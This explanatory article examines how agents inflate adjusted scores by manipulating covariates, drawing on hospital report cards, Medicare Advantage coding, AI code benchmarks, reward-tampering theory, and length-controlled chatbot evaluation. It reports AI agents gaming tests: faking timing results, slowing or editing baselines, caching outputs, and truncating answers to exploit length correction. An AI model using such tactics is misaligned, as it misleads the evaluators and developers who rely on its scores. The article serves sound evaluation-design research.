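# AI agents that manipulate the variables used to adjust their scores

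## Adjusted scores and how an agent can change the adjustment

An adjusted score is a result that an evaluator has corrected for circumstances that affected it. For example, health authorities correct a hospital's death rate for how ill its patients were on arrival. Researchers who test whether AI systems can make software faster divide the running time of a standard program by that of the AI's version, so that the score doesn't depend on the size of the task or the speed of the machine. A variable used in such a correction is called a covariate. In these examples, the covariates are the patients' diagnoses and the standard program's running time.

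Evaluators who use this correction assume, often without saying so, that the party being evaluated, or agent, cannot change the covariate. If the agent can change the covariate or the record of it, its adjusted score may improve without any change in its work. This is called covariate manipulation. The agent may be a surgeon, a hospital, an insurance company or an AI agent, meaning a language model that runs code and edits files on its own to complete a task.

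### Why evaluators adjust

Raw results are unfair to whoever takes the hard cases, and they discourage people from taking them. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) studies the public report cards that New York and Pennsylvania issued on heart bypass surgery in the 1990s. It notes that without a correction for the patients' condition, surgeons who treat the most serious cases necessarily look like poor surgeons. A surgeon with a reputation to protect then has a reason to turn the sickest patients away.

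Insurers have the same incentive when they are paid a flat amount per member, because they lose money on the chronically ill and profit from the healthy. They usually respond by designing plans to attract people who will cost little, which Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, call cream-skimming. Paying insurers more for sicker members removes the incentive, provided the extra payment matches the extra expected cost.

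Tests of AI agents need adjusted scores because raw scores from different tasks can't be meaningfully added together. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on ten machine-learning competitions, some scored by error, where lower is better, and others by measures where higher is better. They converted each result to a scale on which a do-nothing submission earns 0 and the original contest's gold-medal threshold earns 100, and they gave medium-complexity competitions twice the weight of low-complexity ones. Unlike many other adjustments, these are beyond the agent's control, because they come from old leaderboards, the competition's own data or labels that existed before the agent began work.

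### Three forms of adjustment

In health insurance the usual adjustment multiplies a payment by a risk score, a number that predicts how costly a person's care will be:

payment = base rate × risk score

The largest example is Medicare Advantage, the private-plan option within Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, regardless of how much care the member uses. The government has its own records of each member's age and sex, but the diagnoses come from the insurer, which gathers them from records of its members' care. The diagnoses from one year set the payment for the next. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, reports in its yearly review, *The Medicare Advantage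 program* (2026), that 55 percent of eligible people were in these plans in 2025. It expects payments to the plans to reach $615 billion in 2026.

Geruso and Layton write the risk score as a sum of fixed weights, one for each recorded condition and one for the member's age-and-sex group. The government estimates the weights by regressing spending on conditions among people in traditional Medicare, and scales them so that the average score there is 1.0. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, in a plan that receives $12,000 a year for an average member. The insurer receives $10,943 for him. If it then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it receives $12,911, although his health is the same. Geruso and Layton point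 out that the formula relies on the assumption that recorded conditions belong to the patient and do not vary with the insurer.

Hospital comparisons set a result against its predicted value. A statistical model takes the recorded age and diagnoses of each patient, predicts how many deaths the hospital would see if it performed at the average, and the evaluator subtracts:

adjusted result = observed deaths − expected deaths

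To put large and small hospitals on one scale, the evaluator may divide observed deaths by expected deaths instead. Suppose a hospital had 10 deaths and 10 were expected. The difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.0, which is average performance. If the staff enter more diagnoses for the same patients and the prediction rises to 12.5, the difference becomes −2.5 and the ratio becomes 0.8, although the number of deaths is still 10. To reach 0.8 through better care, with the prediction still at 10, the hospital would have had to prevent two of those deaths.

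For software the common form is a ratio to a baseline, the reference result against which the evaluator compares the agent's own:

speedup = baseline time ÷ time of the agent's program

*GPUPhysBench* (2026) and *PerfCodeBench* (2026), two tests of AI-written code, both use speedup, which is the baseline's running time divided by that of the agent's program. If the program runs in 80 milliseconds against a baseline of 100, its speedup is 1.25. If the agent slows the baseline to 160 milliseconds, the speedup rises to 2.0. With the original baseline, the agent would have had to cut its program's time to 50 milliseconds to get the same score. In ratios like these, multiplying the covariate (the baseline time) by some factor raises the score as much as dividing the outcome (the program's time) by the same factor, and a reader can't tell from the final score which happened.

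Some evaluators use two reference points. *PerfCodeBench* also reports how much of the gap between a baseline program and an expert's program the agent has closed, as a score limited to between 0 and 1. If the expert's program takes 50 milliseconds, the 80-millisecond program closes 40 percent of the gap when the baseline takes 100 milliseconds and 73 percent when it takes 160. The upper limit restricts what an agent can gain from a slow baseline, but a score well below 1 can still rise substantially.

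The choice between two defensible baselines can change a score even when nobody interferes with them. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of speeding up whole applications, includes a check in which the evaluators gave the original programs better build and runtime settings without changing the source code. When these programs served as the baseline on the nine tasks where the settings changed, GPT-6 Astra's average score over three runs fell slightly, from 50.59 to 48.47 percent.

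### Misreporting, genuine change and selection

An agent can profit from an adjustment in several ways, which require different defences. One is misreporting, which changes the record of a covariate but not the underlying fact. An AI agent misreports if it changes a baseline in a results file from 100 milliseconds to 160. A hospital misreports if it enters diagnoses its patients do not have.

"Misreporting" fits less well when the new entry is true. Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for a range that runs from extra diagnostic services that patients value to outright fraud, and KFF likewise says that heavier recording of diagnoses is not necessarily fraudulent. But true entries still distort the payment. The government estimated its weights in traditional Medicare, where doctors need to record only the diagnoses that support the services they bill. An insurer that records every diagnosis it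 can find therefore makes its members look sicker than the same people would look in traditional Medicare. These cases belong with misreporting, even though each entry is true, because the record changes without any change in the patient's health.

An agent makes a genuine change when it alters the quantity that the covariate measures. In an example from Tam and colleagues, code submitted by an AI agent can change numerical settings that apply to the whole process, including the reference program, which may then run more slowly. The evaluator's clock correctly records 160 milliseconds for the reference. Checking the record would find nothing wrong, so Tam and colleagues restore the required settings before they time the reference, and reject submissions that change prohibited ones. An agent that writes shorter answers because the evaluator corrects for length has also made a genuine change.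 Some genuine changes are unobjectionable. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites work on incentives under which changing a measured feature also improves the true outcome, although the paper's own model assumes that it does not.

In selection, the agent chooses which cases to take without changing the cases or their records. This can improve its score only because the adjustment is imperfect. Dranove and colleagues argue that the analyst can correct only for what is in the database, and the surgeon knows more. For example, two patients may both have "diabetes" on file while the surgeon can see that one is far more ill. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

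Selection can also occur without the agent intending it. MedPAC attributes $57 billion of Medicare Advantage's extra cost in 2026 to members whose risk scores overstate what they would spend, and $22 billion to heavier recording of diagnoses. Part of the $57 billion, however, may simply reflect which people prefer private plans. AI benchmarks mostly prevent selection by fixing the list of tasks and giving no credit for a failure. For example, *GPUPhysBench* assigns a failed submission a speedup of zero, so an agent gains nothing by skipping hard tasks.

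### Outcome tampering and the theory of reward tampering

Manipulating the adjustment differs from outcome tampering, in which the agent falsifies the result itself. In the software example, the agent would leave the baseline at 100 milliseconds and make the clock show 50 for a program that takes 80, which again gives a speedup of 2.0. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a test of code for graphics processors, 134 submissions (3.3 percent of the total) replaced timing functions so that the clock showed running times that were too low.

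Published counts seldom distinguish manipulating the raw score from manipulating the covariates used to adjust it. Researchers group both under reward hacking, the general term for earning a high score through a flaw in the evaluation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) classifies any change to code or settings that alters what the evaluator measures as "tampering", whether it affects the raw score or the adjustment. A high rate of reward hacking therefore does not establish a high rate of covariate manipulation, which is one reason direct evidence on AI agents is thin.

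*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the most careful theoretical account of the wider problem. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a number, the reward, which a reward function computes from information about the world. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt this process. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the function, for example by rewriting its source code. In RF-input tampering, it instead corrupts the information that goes into the function. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

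An adjusted score fits this scheme fairly directly. The adjustment formula corresponds to the reward function, and the outcome and covariates are its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it edits the formula's weights, and with an input if it misreports a covariate. Tampering with the outcome is usually input tampering too, so separating outcomes from covariates makes a finer distinction than Everitt and colleagues do.

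The formal definition by Everitt and colleagues helps classify the harder cases. Input tampering occurs when the agent changes the relationship between the relevant facts and the reward function's observations "beyond its intended range of variation". If the agent leaves that relationship alone and steers into situations that the function overvalues, it is gaming a badly specified function, which they do not count as reward tampering. Selecting easy cases is gaming in this sense, and so is most genuine change. The slowed reference program is a borderline case. Slowing it is tampering if the evaluator meant the baseline to measure the program's speed under standard settings, because the agent has then broken the intended relationship. If the evaluator meant the baseline to be whatever time was recorded, the agent has gamed a poor definition.

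Everitt and colleagues also identify a natural deterrent to input tampering. When the agent and the reward function rely on the same observations, an agent that corrupts them also deprives itself of accurate information. This deterrent is weak for covariates because it disappears when the two use different observations. An insurer that submits extra diagnoses can still consult its own files on the patient, and an AI agent that has inflated a stored baseline can still work from the original figure.

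### Health insurers as a comparison for AI agents

Medicare Advantage is relevant here because the agents, which are insurers, supply the covariates that set their own reward, know the formula and have had many years to respond to it. Researchers can also compare it with traditional Medicare, which covers similar people but where, as Geruso and Layton note, diagnoses do not affect most payments to providers. Kaur and colleagues use the programme as the leading case in a general model of agents that change reported features at a cost, and their equations do not require the agent to be a company. Still, insurers and AI agents differ in ways that affect how much manipulation to expect.

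An insurer has to give up much more than an AI agent does to shift a covariate by a given amount. It has to pay contractors to search medical charts, as Kaur and colleagues mention, and persuade doctors to write the diagnoses down. An AI agent with permission to edit the benchmark file may need to change only one line. A reasoning trace that Thaman reproduces describes the option of altering the number of iterations in a speed test as "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". The difficulty of honest work also matters. When Thaman made tasks harder without opening new loopholes, the rate of exploits of all kinds rose in all 13 models.

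Insurers also face more legal risk than AI agents, which courts cannot fine. In January 2026, affiliates of the health-care group Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over claims that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to records after patient visits, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The settlement resolves allegations only, with no finding of liability. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are disqualification of its submission and a lower reward in training, and both depend on somebody noticing the manipulation.

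An insurer's motive is financial, because the payment is its revenue. How strongly an AI agent pursues a score depends on how its developer trained it. Among the models Thaman tested, all released in 2024 and 2025, the rate of detected exploits on the standard tasks ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The remaining difference favours the evaluator of AI, because a benchmark's operator can rerun a program as often as the budget allows, while nobody can rerun a patient's year under another insurer. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), another test of code optimisation, one answer appeared to run 5,309 times faster than the reference because it stored an earlier result and returned it when the same input was repeated. On fresh inputs it ran 20 times faster. Reruns can protect baselines as well as outcomes. *GPUPhysBench* timed each unchanged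 reference program 13 or 14 times and found a median variation of 0.9 percent, so a jump from 100 to 160 milliseconds would be obvious. This protection works only if the agent cannot interfere with the rerun and a machine can measure the covariate again. An evaluator who corrects for difficulty using only the agent's own estimate has no measurement to repeat.

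## Models of how much manipulation to expect

How far an agent shifts a covariate depends on what it gains from the shift and what it gives up to make it. Economists and computer scientists model this as a game in which the evaluator announces a rule and the agent responds. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the version on which Kaur and colleagues build. In it, the evaluator publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their recorded attributes. After seeing the rule, people can change their attributes, and both sides know what a person must give up to make each change. The evaluator wants decisions that are correct for people's original attributes.

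"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that bases admissions on the number of books in a child's home, because children from homes with many books do well. Parents can respond by filling the attic with unread books. Suppose, for illustration, that the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, admission is worth 2 units to a family, and a book costs 0.05. A family will buy at most 39 books, because 40 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school requires 140 books, families that began with 101 or more will meet the requirement and the rest won't try. The school admits the children it wants, but a family with 101 books has to buy 39 more that it doesn't want.

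### The agent's best response

An adjusted score is a number, so the agent has to decide how far to go as well as whether to manipulate at all. Kaur and colleagues assume a score that adds up weighted covariates and a cost that rises with the square of the shift. With a single covariate, let t be its weight in the score, m the amount by which the agent shifts it, and h a number that sets how steeply the manipulation cost rises:

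net gain = t × m − ½ × h × m²

Each further unit of shift earns t and costs h × m. The agent stops when the two are equal, which gives:

m = t ÷ h

score inflation = t × m = t² ÷ h

If t is 2 and h is 4, the agent shifts the covariate by 0.5. Its score rises by 1, which leaves a net gain of 0.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the manipulation. If the evaluator halves t to 1, the agent shifts the covariate by only 0.25, and each unit of shift raises the score half as much. The score then rises by 0.25, a quarter of the earlier increase.

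The formula for m does not include the covariate's true value, so in this model an insurer with healthy members and an insurer with sick ones add the same amount if their manipulation costs are the same.

The logarithm of a speedup is the logarithm of the baseline time minus the logarithm of the program's time, so the baseline always has a weight of 1. The evaluator can lower that weight only by changing the formula.

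### Signal jamming and unequal costs

If every agent has the same h, the evaluator can calculate the inflation and deduct it from every score. This makes the scores accurate again, but it doesn't stop the manipulation. The deduction is the same whatever an agent does, so the best shift is still t ÷ h. In the example, the evaluator deducts 1 from everyone. An agent that manipulates recovers the 1 and ends up only 0.5 worse off, because of the cost of manipulating, while an honest agent loses the full 1. All the agents would be better off if everyone stopped and the evaluator dropped the deduction, but no agent gains by stopping alone.

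Economists call this signal jamming. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, analysed how it affects workers' careers. Employers judge a worker's ability from past performance and set the wage by the output they expect, so the worker has a reason to put in extra effort to look more able. Employers expect this and aren't fooled, but a worker who didn't put in the extra effort would look less able than the others. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in the mathematics and found that the results stay qualitatively the same. The manipulation in the models here differs from a worker's extra effort because it produces nothing useful.

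If manipulation is equally hard for every agent, all scores rise by the same amount and the rankings stay the same. If it is harder for some agents than others, the rankings can change. Suppose agent A would score 10 honestly and has an h of 4, while agent B would score 8 and has an h of 1. With t at 2, A inflates its score by 1 and B by 4, so they report 11 and 12. Deducting the average inflation of 2.5 from both gives 8.5 and 9.5, which still ranks B above A.

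The agent that reports the higher covariate isn't necessarily the one that manipulated more. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) give each agent its own deterrence parameter, which multiplies the cost of manipulation. In one of their examples, an insurer with a deterrence parameter of 10 reports that 10 percent of its members have a diagnosis, when the true rate is 5 percent. A second insurer, with a parameter of 30, has a true rate of 12 percent and reports about 14 percent. The first insurer doubled its rate, but the second still reports a higher one. Chang and colleagues prove that the reported rate gives only a lower bound on an agent's deterrence parameter, because the same report could come from sicker members or from more manipulation.

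### Why the evaluator should underweight the covariate

A lower weight reduces manipulation, but it also corrects less for real differences between agents. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how an evaluator should balance the two when agents differ in how easily they manipulate. Their evaluator wants each agent's payment to match the true value of the covariate, and sees only a reported value. In the notation used above:

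reported value = true value + t ÷ h

In the main numerical example, the true values and the ease of manipulation (1 ÷ h) each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. A naive evaluator, working from data that agents produced before any payment depended on it, sets the weight t to 1. Agents then manipulate, which raises the variance of the reports to 1 + t², of which only 1 comes from the true values. A new regression would therefore give a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + t²), or 0.5. At that weight agents manipulate less, the reports become more accurate, and the next regression gives 0.8. Further regressions give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weights eventually settle at about 0.68. This is the fixed point, where a regression on the data produced under a weight gives that same weight.

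The fixed point isn't the best weight. Once the evaluator has made the best flat deduction for average inflation, the average squared error in payments is:

error = (1 − t)² + t⁴

The first term is the error from correcting too little for true differences. The second is the error from rewarding agents for differences in manipulation, which a flat deduction cannot remove. The error is 1.0 when t is 1, which is no better than ignoring the covariate. It falls to 0.32 at the fixed point and is lowest, at 0.29, when t is about 0.59.

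Frankel and Kartik explain why reducing the weight from the fixed point always helps. At the fixed point, the evaluator is making the best use of the reports it has, so a small change in the weight does almost no harm. The same change makes the reports more accurate, and that benefit is proportional to the change. In the example, lowering t by 0.01 reduces the error due to poor information by about 0.0064 and adds only 0.0004 of error from underusing the reports.

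The evaluator has to be able to commit to the lower weight. When agents respond to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their reports gives 0.74, so the evaluator will appear to be underusing the reports. If agents expect it to raise the weight, they will manipulate accordingly, and the weight will end up back at 0.68. Competition makes commitment harder, because a college that underused test scores would lose out to colleges that used them fully. A search engine with market power, however, can choose how much weight to give a manipulable signal. Medicare is the only payer in its programme, and an AI developer sets the reward its own model trains on, so both are closer to the search engine.

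The improvement from 0.32 to 0.29 is modest, but the gain can be much larger when the agents who manipulate most easily have low true values. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for online sellers, since those willing to buy fake reviews may also sell worse products. In an extreme case, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed weight gives almost perfect accuracy.

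The result depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A higher weight reveals more about skill at manipulation, and Frankel and Kartik show that the advice reverses when the evaluator cares enough about that skill. With their manipulability parameter at 1 and the two traits uncorrelated, the threshold is reached when that skill makes up about 38 percent of the evaluator's concern. An evaluator testing how resourceful an AI agent is might pass that threshold, but one comparing the quality of its code would not. Frankel and Kartik's analysis is also limited to a single covariate and payments that rise linearly with it. With several covariates, they expect that the evaluator should reduce the weight more on the more manipulable ones, and Kaur and colleagues find that the right amount of shrinkage depends on which covariates the evaluator keeps.

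### Open-ended payment and zero-sum adjustment

In the models so far, the evaluator pays for each agent's inflation. Medicare Advantage works roughly this way, since an extra diagnosis raises one insurer's payment without directly reducing another's. The total paid out has no fixed limit, and with n identical agents, inflation raises it by n × t² ÷ h.

In a zero-sum adjustment, one agent's gain is another's loss. This happens when the evaluator divides a fixed budget or measures each agent against the group average. An agent that shifts its covariate then also raises the average by a fraction 1 ÷ n of its own inflation. It therefore earns t × (1 − 1/n) per unit of shift, and its best response becomes:

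m = (t ÷ h) × (1 − 1/n)

A zero-sum rule halves the manipulation when there are two agents but reduces it by only 1 percent when there are 100. The rule protects the budget, but it barely weakens the incentive in a large group. For example, with ten agents, t = 2 and h = 4, each agent shifts its covariate by 0.45 at a cost of about 0.4. No agent's adjusted score changes, because the average rises by as much as each score does.

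Competition for rank has a similar result. *Strategic Ranking* (2021) models applicants ranked by a designer on a single score, and finds that in equilibrium their efforts leave their ranks, and so their rewards, unchanged. Ranks do change if the difficulty of raising a score differs as much between applicants as it does between A and B above. In a zero-sum scheme, B's manipulation then takes money or rank from A, so A has a reason to expose it. In an open-ended scheme, only the payer has a reason to do so.

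### What stops escalation

In the basic model, the agent stops because each further unit of shift costs more than the last. Chang and colleagues state the more general condition that the cost must rise at an increasing rate and the reward must not. An insurer might meet this condition if it submits the obvious diagnoses first and then has to search harder for each new one.

If each unit of manipulation costs the same amount c, the formula sets no limit for an agent whose t exceeds c. Under open-ended payment, the total then rises until the payer changes the rule. When the evaluator scores agents against the group average, they keep spending to stay level with each other. In a contest for a fixed prize, no agent will knowingly spend more than the prize is worth, which limits spending.

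Penalties can limit manipulation in place of a rising cost. If an agent expects to lose s for each unit of shift, its best response falls to (t − s) ÷ h. In the example with t at 2 and h at 4, an expected penalty of 1 per unit halves the shift to 0.25, and a penalty of 2 stops it. In a zero-sum scheme, the penalty needed to stop manipulation is slightly lower, at t × (1 − 1/n). A penalty of fixed size deters an agent only if the expected loss exceeds the whole net gain from manipulating. An agent that accepts that risk has no reason to manipulate less, unless larger shifts are easier to detect.

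Finally, manipulation may be limited by the covariate's maximum value. A diagnosis, for example, is either recorded or not, and some scores are capped. But by the time agents reach the maximum, the covariate may no longer distinguish between them. In that case, under open-ended payment the payer pays for every patient as if they were the sickest, while under zero-sum adjustment the corrections cancel out and the evaluator is left with the unadjusted results.

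Frankel and Kartik analyse this case in an appendix. To illustrate their formulas, suppose half of all agents have a condition and the other half can falsely claim it at a cost of 0.2. The right payment is 1 for an agent with the condition and 0 for one without it. If the evaluator pays 1 for every claim, everyone claims and the average squared error is 0.5. If it recognises that claims are now uninformative and pays 0.5 for each, everyone still claims, and the error is 0.25. If it commits to paying 0.6 with a claim and 0.4 without one, a false claim gains nothing and the error falls to 0.16. The gap between the two payments can't exceed the cost of a false claim, or false claims would become worthwhile. If false claims cost nothing, the gap must be zero, so the evaluator has to ignore the covariate.

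### Manipulation selected by training

An AI agent can learn to manipulate a covariate without working out a best response. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model tries various actions, and the training algorithm scores them and raises the probability of those that scored well. If some of the model's programs happen to slow the reference program and so earn a higher speedup, training makes such programs more likely, whether or not the model represents the reference program or intends to affect it.

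Whether manipulation occurs can depend on details of the training set-up. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning algorithms that can improve their performance by changing the inputs they will later receive, such as a recommendation system that drives away the users it predicts badly. The researchers found that adding meta-learning, an outer process that tunes the learning algorithm, could lead the system to exploit this opportunity. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, both failed some tests for this behaviour but passed them with a countermeasure.

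Current language models can also start out with this tendency. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models with no training on the tasks earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this. The finding concerns flawed rewards in general and does not address score adjustments separately.

Training algorithms also make an adjustment of their own. Many subtract a baseline from each reward, usually an estimate of the reward to expect on that task. This reduces the random variation in the updates. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a baseline should change only how noisy the updates are and leave the agent's objective as it was. This holds if the baseline does not depend on the action the agent takes. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, b the baseline, and ∇ the rate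 of change as the model's parameters change. The baseline's average contribution to the update, called the policy gradient, is the sum over all actions:

fixed baseline: Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) × b = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

action-dependent baseline: Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) × b(a) = Σ b(a) ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) b(a)

The first line is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The second line need not be zero because b(a) can't be moved outside the sum, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) explains. It equals the gradient of the average baseline. Since the algorithm subtracts the baseline from the reward, training pushes the model to lower the baseline as strongly as to raise the reward.

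For example, suppose a model acts honestly half the time and sabotages the reference the other half, and both actions earn a raw reward of 1. With the baseline fixed at 0.5, both have an adjusted reward of 0.5, and on average training favours neither. If sabotage lowers the baseline to 0, its adjusted reward rises to 1, and training favours it even though the work is no better.

Independence is sufficient for an unbiased gradient, but *Le Critique* (2026) notes that it isn't necessary, because the baseline's contribution only has to average zero. Thomas and Brunskill also show how an algorithm can use an action-dependent baseline without bias by adding back what it subtracted.

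A common method for training language models samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so each response affects its own baseline. This is harmless because, as Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, with G responses it only multiplies the update by (G − 1) ÷ G, compared with a baseline that leaves the response out. With eight responses, the update is seven-eighths as large and points in the same direction. The zero-sum adjustment has the same factor, 1 − 1/n, for the same reason. Some versions of the method also divide by a statistic computed from the whole group, which does bias the gradient, as *ViRA* (2026) points out.

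Han and Hu's argument requires the responses to be independent. Agents that run code on a shared machine could violate this. A run that slows the machine lowers the other runs' scores, and therefore its own baseline.

Even a perfectly independent training baseline doesn't protect against manipulation if the reward includes a covariate the agent can manipulate. For example, if the reward is the speedup over a reference program and the agent can slow that program, the training algorithm correctly estimates how to increase the reward, but the reward is an inflated score.

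### Assumptions that fit AI agents poorly

The assumption of steadily rising cost looks weakest. An AI agent that can edit a results file can change a baseline from 100 milliseconds to 1,600 as easily as to 160. Its cost is closer to a fixed amount, so t ÷ h is a poor guide to how far it will go, and lowering the weight may do little until the manipulation is no longer worth attempting. The formula fits better where the agent has to change something real. For example, an agent that shortens its answers to benefit from a length correction loses more content with each cut.

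The assumption that agents best-respond is also doubtful. The models Thaman tested had the same loopholes available but used them at very different rates. Technical difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences, so h would also have to include whatever training has taught a model to avoid. An evaluator can seldom observe what a model has learned to avoid, and further training can change it. Hardt and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the cost, although their method tolerates some error. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, it outperformed a standard classifier even when their model of the spammers' costs was substantially wrong.

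The models also assume that agents know the rule. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy an unreliable way to prevent manipulation because outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. An AI agent in training gets information about the rule from its reward after every attempt.

Kaur and colleagues assume that the evaluator has data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate. This assumption suits AI better than health care. Medicare has to use data from traditional Medicare as an approximation, whereas the operator of a software benchmark can time the reference program before the agent starts.

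## Experiments on evaluations that correct for answer length

An evaluator who corrects for the length of an answer cannot measure it in advance, because the agent sets it by writing the answer. Researchers tested such corrections on chatbots in 2024, and the results show how far an adjusted score can move when somebody deliberately changes the length.

Evaluators correct for length because both human and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval, a chatbot test from 2023, gives 805 instructions to the tested model and a baseline model. By 2024 the baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as the judge. For each pair of answers, the judge outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposed an adjusted win rate, which estimates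 how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

### How the length correction works

The first step is to fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the length of its answer and the difficulty of the instruction:

chance of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

model term = θm − θb

length term = φ × tanh(d ÷ s)

instruction term = (ψm − ψb) × γ

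The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50 percent. θm and θb are the general quality of the tested model and the baseline. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the tested model's chances. The tanh function flattens large differences, so one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and two as 0.96. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψm and ψb measure how much difficulty matters to each model.

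The second step is to set d to zero, which removes the length term, and to average the predictions over all the instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average of logistic(model term + instruction term)

Suppose on some instruction the model term is −0.4, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is 0. The sum is 0.2, which gives a 55 percent chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40 percent.

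Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models together, and then fit the other terms for each model separately. This keeps old scores fixed when a new model joins the leaderboard, but it also makes φ, the weight on the length covariate, depend on the tested model's own answers. A developer who changes those answers can change both the covariate and its weight.

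Adjusting for answer length differs from adjusting a hospital's results for how ill its patients were on arrival, because a model determines the length of its own answers. Removing the effect of length therefore removes some of the model's own effect on its score, including any credit for an answer that was longer because it was more useful. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare models as if their answers had the same length.

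### Asking for longer or shorter answers

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with their standard prompts, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be concise. The raw win rate of one GPT-4 Turbo version ranged from 22.9 percent when the model was asked to be concise to 64.3 percent when it was asked for detail, while its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Across the models, the standard deviation of the three scores, relative to their size, fell from 26 to 10 percent with the correction.

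Five of the six models still had a higher length-adjusted win rate when asked for detail than with the standard prompt, and Claude 2.1 gained 5 points, from 25.3 to 30.3. Some of this may be deserved, since a request for detail can change an answer's content as well as its length. The manipulation takes very little effort, because a developer only has to add one sentence to the prompt.

The adjusted scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is evidence that the correction removes more error than it adds, although Arena voters also favor longer answers. The models that fell furthest in the rankings after the correction were open models that their developers had trained on preference judgments. Dubois and colleagues consider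 this consistent with those models having exploited the raw score's bias towards length.

### Why the correction rewarded truncated answers

One attack tested in the same paper works only because of the correction. The attacker keeps the GPT-4 answers that are much better than the baseline's and about the same length, and cuts the rest to a few characters. The resulting set of answers has a raw win rate of 3.7 percent, but scores 25.9 percent with a simple version of the length correction.

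Suppose that the attacker truncates 90 percent of the answers and that these win 1 percent of the time, while the remaining 10 percent win 80 percent of the time. The raw win rate is 8.9 percent. Because the very short answers nearly always lose and the answers of normal length usually win, the regression attributes the losses to length and produces a large φ. Setting the length difference to zero then predicts that the truncated answers, at full length, would have won as often as the ones the attacker left intact. Ignoring differences in difficulty, the adjusted win rate is 80 percent. The prediction is wrong because the attacker left intact only the answers that were already winning.

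The recorded lengths are accurate, so checking them would not reveal the attack. The attacker chooses to truncate answers that would have lost anyway, and the attack succeeds because the regression cannot distinguish these from answers that lost because they were short.

Dubois and colleagues responded with a penalty on large values of φ, a form of shrinkage, so that the regression attributes more of a model's losses to the model itself. This reduced the attacker's score from 25.9 to 12.2 percent and barely affected ordinary models. The remaining gain is 8.5 points over the raw score of 3.7. They also tested two simpler corrections:

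| Score | Sensitivity to the three prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from truncation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-normalised score divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced score averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. It is easy to exploit because a few answers can determine half the score. If 20 long answers win 80 percent of the time and 785 short ones win 2 percent, the balanced score is 41 percent, although the model won only about 4 percent of its comparisons.

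The gain in the raw win rate is zero by definition, because gains are measured from the raw score of the same truncated answers. The experiment shows that the correction can greatly overrate a set of bad answers, but this particular attack wouldn't have helped a developer climb the leaderboard. The GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard had adjusted win rates of at least 30.2 percent with their answers intact, which is more than the attacker got even without the penalty. A more selective attack might do better.

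### Choosing a length by instruction

A less destructive method did raise a model's adjusted score. For *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to obey word limits. When they changed only the limit in the prompt, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent. At the best limit, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model.

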